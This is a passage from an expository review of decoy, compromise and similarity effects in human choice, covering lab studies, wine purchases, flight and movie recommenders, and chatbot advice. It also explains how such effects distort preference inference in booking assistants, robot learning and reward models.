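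Cai and Pleskac also warn that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one specific pattern. Leading models of choice make very different predictions about other patterns, so the averages may not apply to the less tidy menus a real system produces.

### Twenty-four ways to display the same options

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect the data, which makes it hard to leave a disappointing result unpublished. Of the 2,293 participants, 1,996 made 12 choices each, picking from three options in a product category such as apartments, laptops or paper towels, and the rest chose from pairs.

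The researchers displayed the attributes as numbers or bar graphs and arranged the options in two layouts and all six orders of target, competitor and decoy, which gave 24 combinations. The decoy favored each of the two main options equally often, so without an attraction effect the target's relative share would average 50%.

When people chose either the target or the competitor, they picked the target about 60% of the time, or about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The target's share was above 50% in all 24 combinations, and significantly so in 23.

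Order made the most difference. The target's relative share was 66% when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last, but only 56% or 57% when the competitor stood between the other two. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people compare adjacent options more readily, and that a decoy in first place becomes the baseline for the options after it. The effect was somewhat stronger with numbers (62%) than with bar graphs (58%).

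In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, which tested only the attraction effect, the layout made no difference on average. This was surprising because layout had mattered a great deal in a series of studies that Spektor and colleagues reviewed. When each option had its own row, people in those studies showed the attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed the similarity effect, little or no attraction effect, and a reversed compromise effect. Hasan and colleagues think their shorter experiment may explain the difference, since people who face many similar choices may develop shortcuts that depend on the layout.

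The 60% figure may not be typical. The researchers included highlighters and paper towels because both had shown strong effects in an earlier study, with relative shares of 80% and 82%. This time the two products averaged about 64%. The three new products (apartments, laptops and cars) averaged 58%, and only 11 of their 24 combinations were individually significant.

The study also doesn't settle the dispute with Frederick and colleagues. A bar graph is a picture, but it shows an exact amount of each attribute, and anyone can see which of two bars is longer. Photographs of hotel rooms are much harder to compare this way.

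### When a decoy hurts the option it resembles

Sometimes a decoy lowers the share of the option it was meant to help, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Frederick and colleagues suspect that a bad option can make similar ones less appealing, as mediocre French food might put someone off excellent French food. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal cherry and normal grape, the share of normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, a borderline result (p = .06).

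Tainting can't easily explain why rectangles have produced repulsion effects, because people aren't disgusted by small rectangles. In the experiments that Spektor and colleagues review, the attraction effect appeared when three rectangles were close together in a row, and reversed when they were arranged in a triangle.

Spektor and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect depends on how precisely people perceive the options. Suppose a user glances at hotels A, B and D and notices that A and D are both close to the meeting and expensive, but can't tell that A is better than D on both counts. D then draws choices away from A, as hotel S, the near-copy of A, does. If the user perceives the hotels more precisely, they notice that A dominates D, and the attraction effect appears.

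This would explain why the attraction effect reverses in people's fastest choices. It also fits the finding that a decoy only slightly worse than the target draws choices away from the target rather than the competitor. It predicts that a vague impression matters less when the decoy is much worse, which most of the relevant experiments support.

People can also form a vague impression of the options because of how they learn about them. When they watch the outcomes of gambles instead of reading the odds, the compromise effect reverses, and the attraction effect shrinks, disappears or reverses. The similarity effect remains, as expected if people need only a rough sense of which options are alike.

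Rath and colleagues explain the conflicting results with shapes differently, arguing that many of the decoys were not really decoys. For example, if the task is to find the rectangle with the largest area, and two rectangles have an area of 50 while the decoy has an area of 40, both larger rectangles beat the decoy equally. This is true even if the decoy is as tall as the target but narrower, and so looks dominated by it on a chart.

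The same is true of hotel D for someone who values a minute at exactly $2.67 and can do the sum. With the cost of travel time added to the price, A and B both come to about $233 and D to about $267. D is the worst hotel, and gives no reason to prefer A to B. D makes people favor A only if they find D harder to compare with B than with A.

To test this, Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes and asked people which would need the least sand to fill out into a square. When the shapes were shown in pairs, people picked the better shape more often when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. When three shapes were arranged in a triangle, the target's relative share was 53.7% for stars and 50.0% for rectangles. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with bars that had reported repulsion, and found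 no reliable effect in either direction.

So some of the reported reversals may be cases of no effect. This explanation is incomplete, however, because rectangles did show some asymmetry in pairs, and other researchers have found an attraction effect with rectangles in a row. A row may make it easier to notice that the target dominates the decoy. In another experiment, people rated two rectangles as easier to compare when they stood side by side than when they were at an angle, especially when they were the target and the decoy.

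*Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) describes a model built on this idea. In its simulations, all three context effects appear if people spend more time comparing similar options, while repulsion can appear if they spend more time comparing dissimilar ones.

### Decoys in the wine aisle

Laboratory menus usually have two or three options, and the experimenter makes sure people look at them. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a large UK grocery chain. The purchases came from 755,158 loyalty-card customers between August and October 2019.

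The records showed what people bought but not what was on the shelf, so Devine and colleagues assumed that each shopper had chosen among the wines that anyone bought in the same store on the same day. They kept only sets of 5 to 20 wines. They measured quality by average ratings on Vivino, a website where people rate wines.

Next they picked 20 pairs of popular wines to serve as targets and competitors. In each pair, one wine was cheaper, the other had better ratings, and shoppers bought the two about equally often. As the decoy, the researchers used the average price and rating of all the other wines in the set, and they checked whether the cheaper wine, the better-rated wine or neither dominated this average.

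When neither wine dominated the average, shoppers split evenly between the cheaper wine and the better one. The cheaper wine's share of the pair's sales rose to about 52% when it dominated the average and fell to about 49% when the better wine did. The shift grew as a wine dominated more of the others. In the hotel example, a shift to 52% would move the estimated value of a minute from $2.67 to only about $2.80.

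The effect came mostly from people who rarely bought wine. Frequent buyers stayed close to an even split, which fits Huber, Payne and Puto's claim that decoys have little influence on people who already know what they want.

The 1% or 2% shift is not a reliable estimate for decoys in general, because the effect could be larger among shoppers who did compare the wines. Many shoppers probably never looked at most of the shelf, and nobody saw the "average" wine. The sets also leave out wines that nobody bought, although a bottle so bad that no one buys it would be the purest decoy.

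The bias could also go the other way, because nobody assigned shoppers to shelves at random. If stores stock what local customers like, customers in stores with different ranges may have different tastes. This choice set confounding could produce a difference in sales without any decoy effect. Devine and colleagues controlled for the day of the week, the number of wines, and the best and average price and rating in the set, but not for the individual store. An experiment avoids this problem, and a large one on a flight-booking site found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

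### What strengthens, removes or reverses each effect

Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in marketing journals and found that most still did not involve real purchases. This matters because real stakes seem to affect the attraction and compromise effects differently. When people had to pay for what they chose, the attraction effect was stronger, but the compromise effect was weaker in most of the studies that checked.

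Letting people buy nothing also weakened the compromise effect. Perhaps some people pick the middle option only because they have to pick something. If so, when an assistant forces a choice among three options, people will pick the middle one more often than their preferences justify.

The table below compares the conditions. A dash means that the sources named in that row report no result.

| Condition | Attraction effect | Compromise effect | Similarity effect | Source |
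|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or words instead of numbers | Weaker or absent | — | — | Frederick and colleagues; Yang and Lynn |
| Decoy first, target second, competitor last | Stronger | — | — | Hasan and colleagues |
| Each option in a column instead of a row | Weak or absent in earlier studies, unchanged in the registered report | Reversed | Appears in columns, reversed in rows | Spektor and colleagues; Hasan and colleagues |
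| Shapes in a triangle instead of a row | Absent or reversed for rectangles, present for stars | — | — | Spektor and colleagues; Rath and colleagues |
| Learning from outcomes instead of descriptions | Weaker, absent or reversed | Reversed | Unchanged | Spektor and colleagues |
| Tight deadline | Weaker or absent | Weaker | Still appears | Spektor and colleagues |
| Frequent buyers | Weaker or absent | — | — | Devine and colleagues |
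| Real purchases instead of hypothetical ones | Stronger | Weaker or unchanged | — | Lang |
| Option to buy nothing | Mixed results | Weaker | — | Lang |
| Undesirable options | Weaker | — | — | Lang |

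## Do the effects appear when a system has selected the options?

When a recommender system picks the options, users may judge the system as well as the options. A poor suggestion could make a similar one look better, or it could make the whole list look carelessly chosen. The few experiments that test this with real recommendations have conflicting results.

### A movie recommender

In *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023) ran randomized experiments on a movie recommendation platform. Participants rated at least 20 movies and then saw lists of five recommendations. Some lists were personalized, using an algorithm that predicted what each person would like from their ratings. Others showed movies that users in general had rated highly. A note above each list explained how the system had chosen the movies. Some lists of each kind included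 a decoy.

In the non-personalized lists, the decoy increased demand for the target, as in the traditional experiments. In the personalized lists, it reduced demand for the target, and more people chose no movie. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment online.

Mousavi and colleagues think that people expect more from a personalized list, so they take an obviously inferior movie as a sign that the system is unreliable. Suppose an assistant says it has chosen three hotels based on a user's past trips, including hotel D, which is farther away and more expensive than hotel A. The user may conclude that the assistant has misunderstood what they want, and so trust its suggestion of A less.

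Firmer preferences among movies picked to suit people could shrink the attraction effect toward zero, but they would not explain why the decoy hurt the target. Mousavi (2023), in *Studying User Behavior in Digital Platforms*, found a similar reaction to sponsored items in personalized lists. Users responded badly to sponsored items even when the items matched their tastes, and worse when the system showed that the match was close. So people's responses to an option seem to depend on why they think it is on the list, as well as on how good it is.

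The extra refusals complicate any inference from these choices. A system might conclude that someone who picked nothing dislikes all five movies, when they had actually lost confidence in the list. Refusals also lower every movie's share, so the odds of choosing the target over its rivals change only if the target loses proportionally more than they do.

### A flight-booking site

Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, tested decoys on people searching for real flights on a flight comparison site. The site normally highlights two itineraries above its results, the cheapest and the fastest. In the experiment, some users also saw a third, labeled "Featured", which was a decoy for one of these two. For example, a decoy for the fastest flight was no cheaper and no faster than that flight, but it was faster than the cheapest one.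 If the results contained decoys for both flights, the site picked one at random.

The main analysis covers 146,851 search sessions from 2019. About 17% of users selected at least one flight, and about 5% selected the cheapest or fastest flight from the highlighted panel. Highlighting a decoy changed these figures by less than half a percentage point, and neither change was statistically significant. In sessions where the decoy could have favored either flight, about 2% of users picked the target and about 2% picked the competitor, a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

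The experiment was large enough to rule out a 60/40 split between target and competitor, like the one in Hasan and colleagues' registered report. Here, that split would have meant roughly 2.5% for the target and 1.6% for the competitor, a gap more than twice the margin of error. But a shift to 52%, like the one in the wine purchases, would have produced a gap of less than 0.2 points, which could easily have gone undetected.

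Rafai and colleagues also split the sessions by the number of flights in the results, the time left before departure, the ticket price, the user's device, and how similar the cheapest and fastest flights were in price and duration. Only one of these 12 subgroups, searches made more than 28 days before departure, showed a significant difference between target and competitor. In that subgroup, 2.26% picked the target and 1.72% the competitor, so the target's relative share was about 57%.

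This would be a sizeable effect if it were real, but 12 independent tests have nearly a 50% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The competitor did slightly better than the target in searches closer to departure. In further exploration, Rafai and colleagues found an effect among searches from Germany and a reversed effect among searches made between a week and a month before departure. They draw no strong conclusions from any of these results because they ran so many tests.

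### Why the two experiments might differ

Personalization alone cannot explain the difference. The cheapest and fastest flights are the same for everyone who makes the same search, so based on the movie experiment, a decoy should help its target. Users might have thought the "Featured" flight was an advertisement. If that had damaged their trust in the site, they should have selected fewer flights overall, but they didn't.

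A more likely reason is that the flight experiment changed less of what people saw. Both versions of the site included the decoy in the results, and the experiment only moved it into the panel at the top. Anyone who read the whole list saw the same options either way. Rafai and colleagues doubt that many people did, since an average search returned more than 38 itineraries, and the length of the list made no clear difference to the result.

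The panel may also have played only a small part in people's decisions. Users selected a flight in 10,877 sessions, but chose a recommended one in only 2,789 of them, about a quarter. In most of the other sessions, users had presumably found a flight that suited them better further down the page. Users of the movie platform, by contrast, had only five recommendations to compare.

Dominance was probably also harder to see. People care about a flight's airline and departure time as well as its price and duration. If the fastest flight leaves at 6 a.m. and the decoy at 10 a.m., someone who hates early mornings could reasonably choose the decoy, even though it is slower and more expensive. The researchers tried to limit this problem by using the decoy that left closest to the target's departure time, but they had to choose from existing flights, whereas a laboratory researcher can invent a decoy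 that is worse in every way people care about.

Many travelers may also have known what they wanted before they saw the panel. Rafai and colleagues looked for a stronger effect where the cheapest and fastest flights were similar in price or duration, and found no consistent pattern. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because travelers may still have preferred one of two similar flights.

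Finally, the users could leave and check another site or come back next week, whereas participants in most experiments have to choose from the options in front of them. Rafai and colleagues mention experiments that imitated pages from Kickstarter and Groupon and did find an attraction effect, so the online format doesn't seem to prevent it. But those participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study. Because the movie and flight experiments differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

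### Decoys that nobody planted

A recommender system can produce decoys by accident. In *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022) collected the top 100 results for "monitor" every day for 30 days from Amazon's Japanese and Australian sites and from JD, a Chinese retailer. They looked for decoys within each row of results because an earlier test with 27 students suggested that people tend to compare products in the same row. On an average day, about 5 of the 25 rows on each Amazon site and about 11 of the 20 rows on JD contained a decoy.

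Twenty other students then chose monitors from copies of these rows, first with an ordinary monitor in place of the decoy and later with the original rows. On the Japanese site, the targets' average share of picks was 25 percentage points higher in the original rows than in the altered ones, while the competitors' was 12 points higher. The difference between targets and competitors was proportionally larger on the other two sites.

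Some of this would happen without any context effect. The ordinary monitors were more attractive than the decoys and drew more picks away from the other options in the row. Under the softmax rule, popular options lose more percentage points than unpopular ones, so the targets could have lost more because they were more popular. That doesn't explain the result for JD, where students picked competitors more often than targets. But all 20 students saw the two versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

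Search results can contain accidental decoys too. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 841 search sessions from three earlier user studies. They counted a document as a decoy if it closely resembled another result but was much less relevant. The odds of a click were 24% to 141% higher for documents with a decoy, depending on the study, after adjustment for the document's position, the task and the user. Users also rated these documents as more useful.

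However, nobody assigned the decoys at random. A search engine may return several similar documents because they all address the main point of the question, and people might click the best of them for the same reason. Clicking on search results also differs from choosing between hotels, because a user can click on more than one result. The extra clicks on one result therefore don't have to reduce the clicks on its competitors.

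In one of the three studies, Chen and colleagues also found that the increase in clicks occurred mainly in the easier tasks, and that the increase in usefulness ratings was larger for topics users knew little about. The second result fits the weaker effect among frequent wine buyers.

Decoys may also affect explicit ratings. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Carsten Eickhoff in which paid assessors gave a document a higher relevance rating when they saw it next to a clearly worse one. If developers train a search system on such ratings, it may learn to overrate documents that happened to be shown next to worse ones.

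### Advice from a chatbot

The Behavioural Insights Team is a British organization that applies behavioral science to policy. In its study *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US made a series of choices, some with help from a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One choice, taken from Ariely's well-known example, was between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print plus online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

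Without the chatbot, the decoy did not increase the share of people who chose print plus online. It did reduce the online-only share by about 10 percentage points, so roughly one person in ten must have picked the decoy. Many people apparently overlooked or ignored that they could have had online access for the same price. The result therefore does not meet one of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions for an attraction effect, which is that people can see that the decoy is the worse option.

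BIT gave the other participants different kinds of access to the chatbot. The estimates below come from its regression:

| Access to the chatbot | Chose online only, without decoy | Chose online only, with decoy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Optional | 83% | 65% | 18 points |
| Had to send it at least one message | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Had to send a message, and the chatbot asked questions to encourage reflection | 81% | 64% | 17 points |

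BIT had expected the chatbot to weaken the effect, and its own tests of the chatbot suggest why that didn't happen. When there was no decoy, the chatbot sometimes described the $125 subscription as a pricing trick, which steered people toward the cheaper one. When there was a decoy, it correctly warned that the print-only offer pushes people toward print plus online, but it still recommended that option as the most logical choice, based on the comparison that the decoy creates.

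These estimates are less certain than the trial's size suggests. Only 70% of the people who had to message the chatbot finished the study, compared with 94% of those without it, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this uneven dropout could account for the result. The measure also counts everyone who left the online-only option, including those who picked the decoy. When participants later chose between gym memberships without the chatbot, BIT found no significant differences between the groups.

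In this trial, the researchers wrote the options and the chatbot only gave advice. An AI assistant often writes the options and also gives advice, for example by marking one as recommended. If the user follows the recommendation, their choice partly reflects the assistant's opinion.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested choices made entirely within a chat. A chatbot took 1,648 people through six classic decision problems, none of which had a decoy. The problems covered only two biases, the framing effect, where people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and status quo bias, where people tend to stick with whatever the problem describes as the current arrangement.

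Both biases appeared in the chat. Some participants first had a demanding conversation in which the chatbot described four musicians by reference to one another, so people had to remember earlier details. This made the biases stronger in some of the problems. The same may not be true of decoys. Tight deadlines weaken the attraction effect, so a demanding conversation might weaken it too if it leaves people less able to compare the options.

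### Options written by a language model

No published experiment appears to have tested for context effects in menus written by a language model by randomly adding or removing an option and then having people choose. Several researchers have tested whether decoys influence language models' own choices, but those results don't show how people respond to menus the models write.

Other studies cover parts of the problem. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), 348 people chose movies, books and podcasts. A personalized version of ChatGPT sorted the options for some of them, but everyone could still see all 150 options. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two randomized studies in which a language model wrote the explanations for recommended products. The researchers varied the explanations but not the set of products.

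*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It used GPT-5 to draft questions like those Claude asks through AskUserQuestion. Each question had two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers selected 18 of the 54 drafts. Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each of the assistant's recommendations, and the other half got the recommendations straight away.

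Because each question always had the same two options, the study cannot show whether a third would have changed people's answers. It does show that answering the questions affected what people did next. Those who answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%.

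Part of that increase is reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just stated. But the researchers had planted mistakes, such as a two-week wait for a lock the user needed within one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group. They were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%). An assistant that treats this acceptance as confirming what it inferred from the earlier answers would become overconfident.

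## How wrong are the inferred preferences if context effects are ignored?

Suppose the users of a booking assistant split evenly between hotels A ($220, 5 minutes from the meeting) and B ($140, 35 minutes). The assistant then adds a decoy, hotel D ($240, 10 minutes), and the picks become 60% for A, 36% for B and 4% for D. These shares are made up but plausible. A gets 62.5% of the picks that go to either A or B, and the average target in Hasan and colleagues' registered report got about 60%.

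To estimate what a minute is worth to these users, the assistant needs a price weight, which is the utility a user loses with each dollar spent. The earlier examples assumed that $50 of advantage multiplies the odds by e, so the weight is 1/50, or 0.02 per dollar. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A costs $80 more than B, which lowers its utility by 80 × 0.02 = 1.6.
2. A saves 30 minutes, which raises its utility by 30w, where w is the unknown weight of a minute.
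3. Under the softmax rule, the difference in utility equals the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of A against B are 60 to 36, or 1.67, and the logarithm of that is 0.51.
4. So 30w − 1.6 = 0.51, which gives w = 0.0704.
5. Dividing by the price weight gives 0.0704 / 0.02, or $3.52 a minute.

Before the assistant added D, the odds were even, so their logarithm was zero and the same steps gave $2.67. The decoy raised the estimate by about a third, though nobody's preferences about time or money changed.

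This calculation ignores D's own share. With these weights, the softmax rule predicts that 23% of users would book D, but only 4% did, which should alert the assistant to a problem. If the assistant instead adjusts both weights to match all three shares, it gets $2.88 a minute, which looks much better. But to explain why so few people booked D, it has to assume that users are almost four times as sensitive to price as before. Most of the error is now in how reliably it thinks users choose the better hotel. It would expect 98% of them to choose a hotel with a $50 advantage, when the true figure is 73%.

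The error also depends on how different the hotels are. If A and B were only 5 minutes and $13.33 apart, users who value a minute at $2.67 would still split evenly between them. If a decoy then changed the odds to 60 to 36, the assistant's estimate of a minute's value would rise to $7.77, because it would have to explain the same shift with a time difference one-sixth as large.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the assumed model of human choice can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preferences, if someone constructs the model errors to do harm. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The hotel example is similar. For any given pair of hotels, the error in dollars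 per minute is proportional to the shift in the logarithm of the odds, but it can grow without limit as the difference in travel time shrinks.

The decoy does this harm only because the assistant doesn't account for it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that correctly modeled how a person's choices departed from the softmax rule with systems that wrongly modeled those choices as following it. The wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made preferences easier to infer.

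### More picks from the same menu

It is tempting to think that enough data will fix the problem. If the shares stay at 60%, 36% and 4%, this is what happens to the estimate:

| Number of picks | A, B and D | Estimated value of a minute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15, 9 and 1 | $3.52 | $2.14 to $4.90 |
| 100 | 60, 36 and 4 | $3.52 | $2.83 to $4.21 |
| 10,000 | 6,000, 3,600 and 400 | $3.52 | $3.45 to $3.59 |

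With 25 picks, the range still includes the right answer, $2.67. With 100 it doesn't, and with 10,000 the assistant is almost certain of a wrong number. The range only measures chance variation in which users turned up, and that averages out with more picks. The bias doesn't, because in step 3 the assistant assumes for every pick that the odds depend only on the two hotels' utilities.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a general version of this for comparisons between two options. When no set of scores can reproduce people's choices, fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those choices. More data brings the estimate nearer to those scores, but they may still be a poor description of what people want.

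The assistant also cannot detect the problem from this menu alone, because some pair of utilities will explain any split between A and B. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) give the example of a person who picks option a 80% of the time and options b and c 10% each. If IIA holds, the person would choose a over b eight times out of nine when c is absent. If each option can change the appeal of the others, these shares are compatible with any split between a and b. They prove that choices from menus of a single size, however many there are, cannot identify a model that allows for such influences. The assistant therefore has to see some users choose without D to learn how D affects their choices.

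### Two listings for one hotel

Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. Suppose two booking sites sell the same room at hotel A, and the assistant lists both offers. Half the users still want hotel A and half want hotel B. Those who want A don't care which site they use, so each offer for A gets 25% of the picks and B gets 50%.

The odds of either A listing against B are now 1 to 2. Under a softmax model, this means B's utility is higher by ln 2, or 0.69, which is worth about $35 at the same price weight. The estimated value of a minute falls from $2.67 to $1.51. With five listings for A, each gets 10% of the picks, B appears to be better by ln 5, and the estimate drops to almost zero. An assistant that searched more booking sites for close hotels would conclude that its users don't mind long journeys.

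Xu and colleagues describe the softmax rule in another way that makes the mistake easier to see. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random bonus that reflects the chooser's particular tastes, and people pick the option with the highest total. If each bonus is drawn independently from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match the softmax rule. Independence is reasonable for hotels that have little in common. But a user who especially likes hotel A will like it on both booking sites, so the two listings should share one bonus. The softmax rule instead gives A two chances to draw a high bonus, so it overestimates how often people choose A.

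An assistant can merge exact copies before it infers anything. It is less clear what it should do with two hotels on the same street, or two drafts of an email that differ in one paragraph.

### Similar paths for a robot

Roboticists met this problem when they tried to infer people's goals from the way they move. A person who walks around a table to the right could have taken thousands of slightly different paths, so near-duplicates are everywhere. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a choice rule that divides the weight of each path by how crowded its surroundings are:

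P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / [the sum of s(path, other path) over every available path, itself included]

R is the person's reward, which plays the same role as utility. The function s measures how similar two paths are, and shrinks toward zero as their features become more different. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

The rule handles the duplicate listings correctly. If identical listings have a similarity of one, and A and B have a similarity of zero, the total similarity in the denominator is two for each listing of A and one for B. If the hotels are equally good, the probabilities are 25% for each listing of A and 50% for B.

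Bobu and colleagues tested the rule on 77 people online, who chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could go left or right, and both routes were equally long. (A third route, straight through the obstacle, caught people who weren't paying attention.) In this group, 47.5% went left. The other group had the same choices plus two more routes on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. This group had only 37 people, too few to tell whether the small drop was real.

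A robot that uses the softmax rule to learn from demonstrations can learn too little from a path that resembles many equally good ones, because the rule gives that path a low probability, and too much from a path with few similar alternatives. In simulations, the softmax rule and LESS each led to better inferences when the simulated person actually followed that rule. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot could compare each demonstration only with a random sample of the possible paths. In two of the three tasks, its inferences from a single demonstration depended less on the sample under LESS than under the softmax rule. When it pooled all 12 demonstrations, the softmax rule gave more consistent results. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so neither result shows which rule was more accurate.

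LESS accounts for the similarity effect, but it can worsen the error caused by the attraction effect. Hotel D resembles hotel A, so LESS predicts that D will take picks from A. If A's odds rise instead, LESS can fit this only by giving A an even higher value. If the similarity between A and D is 0.5 and neither resembles B, an assistant using LESS would infer from the 60/36/4 shares that a minute is worth $4.19, which is even further from $2.67 than the softmax estimate of $3.52.

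### When a chatbot learns from larger menus

Similar answers can also make a chatbot learn the opposite of what most people want. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people like one kind of answer (the popular kind) and 40% like another (the unpopular kind), and people are indifferent between answers of the kind they like. If the menu has two popular answers and one unpopular answer, each popular answer gets 30% of the picks and the unpopular one gets 40%. A reward model that follows the softmax rule then scores the unpopular answer higher than either popular answer, by ln(40/30), or 0.29. If the menu had just one answer of each kind, the split would be 60/40 and the popular answer would correctly lead by 0.41.

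As with the dog and cat lovers, IIA fails only because the developer pools picks from people with different tastes. Adding a second popular answer splits the first group's picks but not the second's.

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually also penalize it for departing from its original behavior, but in Xu and colleagues' analysis this penalty matters less as the data grows. So even if unpopular answers score only slightly higher, the chatbot learns to write almost nothing else.

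This happens when the popular kind of answer makes up a larger share of the menu than of the picks. In the three-answer menu, it makes up two-thirds of the answers but gets 60% of the picks. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the untrained model already wrote popular answers 80% of the time, so they made up an average of 66% of the answers in four-answer menus that included both kinds. When a model is already good at writing what people like, its popular answers compete with one another for picks, and training on those picks can make it write popular answers less often.

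Xu and colleagues also trained a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, however many answers they had to choose from.

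When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the trained reward model agreed with the annotators on about 70% of new pairs. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it agreed on fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing. This happens because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The annotators were simulated, and real people might not spread their picks so evenly over three similar answers.

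Menus like this exist outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues mention services in which a language model suggests several replies to a human agent, whose pick then helps train the model. An assistant could also create such a menu by offering three versions of one plan and a single alternative.

One remedy they suggest is to convert each pick from a larger menu into several comparisons between two answers, but this doesn't help in their own example. Out of 100 people, 30 count as preferring the first popular answer to the unpopular one, and 40 count as preferring the unpopular one, so the odds are still 3 to 4. Splitting up picks afterward is not the same as showing people only two options, because those who picked the other popular answer never had to choose between these two.

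### When two options at a time are enough

A choice between two options can't include a third that acts as a decoy or duplicate. If one person who follows the softmax rule makes all the comparisons, the fitted scores approach that person's utilities as the data grows, even if some options are nearly identical. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, ordinary reward models trained on pairs also learned to favor what most people wanted, even when the data came from two kinds of people.

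This protection can fail when the dataset as a whole includes three or more options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a developer pools comparisons from different people, the Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. It depends on which options are in the dataset, so an irrelevant option can change how two others rank, even if it never appears on the same screen as both of them.

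Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show this with five people and three colors:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bob | Red | Green | Blue |
| Carla, Dario and Eve | Blue | Red | Green |

If they compare only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, red beats it 5–0 and blue beats it 3–2. Red then has seven votes in total, blue has six and green has two, so red wins although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on simulated comparisons. The model output "blue" when the data covered two colors and "red" when it covered three.

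A majority prefers blue, but two of the five people like blue least, and nobody likes red least. If those two dislike blue intensely, red may well be the better choice for the group. But whether to choose red should depend on how strongly people feel, not on whether green was included.

Near-duplicate options can also distort the inferred preferences. A second shade of green would widen red's lead over blue from 7–6 to 12–9, because each comparison with green would count twice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) tested this with descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, using a language model to simulate annotators with different tastes. Descriptions of romance got the highest average score in the original data, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions.

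Their remedy resembles LESS. It weights each answer by how different it is from the rest, so a group of near-copies counts for little more than a single answer. With these weights, the average scores for the three topics barely changed when the copies were added. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim the problem is common in practice, and they suspect ordinary descriptions of Paris wouldn't fall so neatly into three groups.

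Some training methods fail even when every comparison is between one popular and one unpopular answer. Xu and colleagues examine two that skip the reward model and score each answer by the chatbot's probability of writing it. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the popular answer and 100 ways to word the unpopular one. To match a 60/40 split in people's choices, each popular wording must be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. But there are ten times as many unpopular wordings, so the chatbot gives the popular answer only 13% of the time. Longer answers can usually be worded in more ways, so these methods may favor them.

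Finally, the scores may not fit even if everyone agrees on the order. If people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will pick A over C 69% of the time. But they might pick A 95% of the time, perhaps because the difference between A and C is easier to see. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses preferences like these, which have a consistent order but can't be represented by any set of scores.

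### Wrong order and wrong strength

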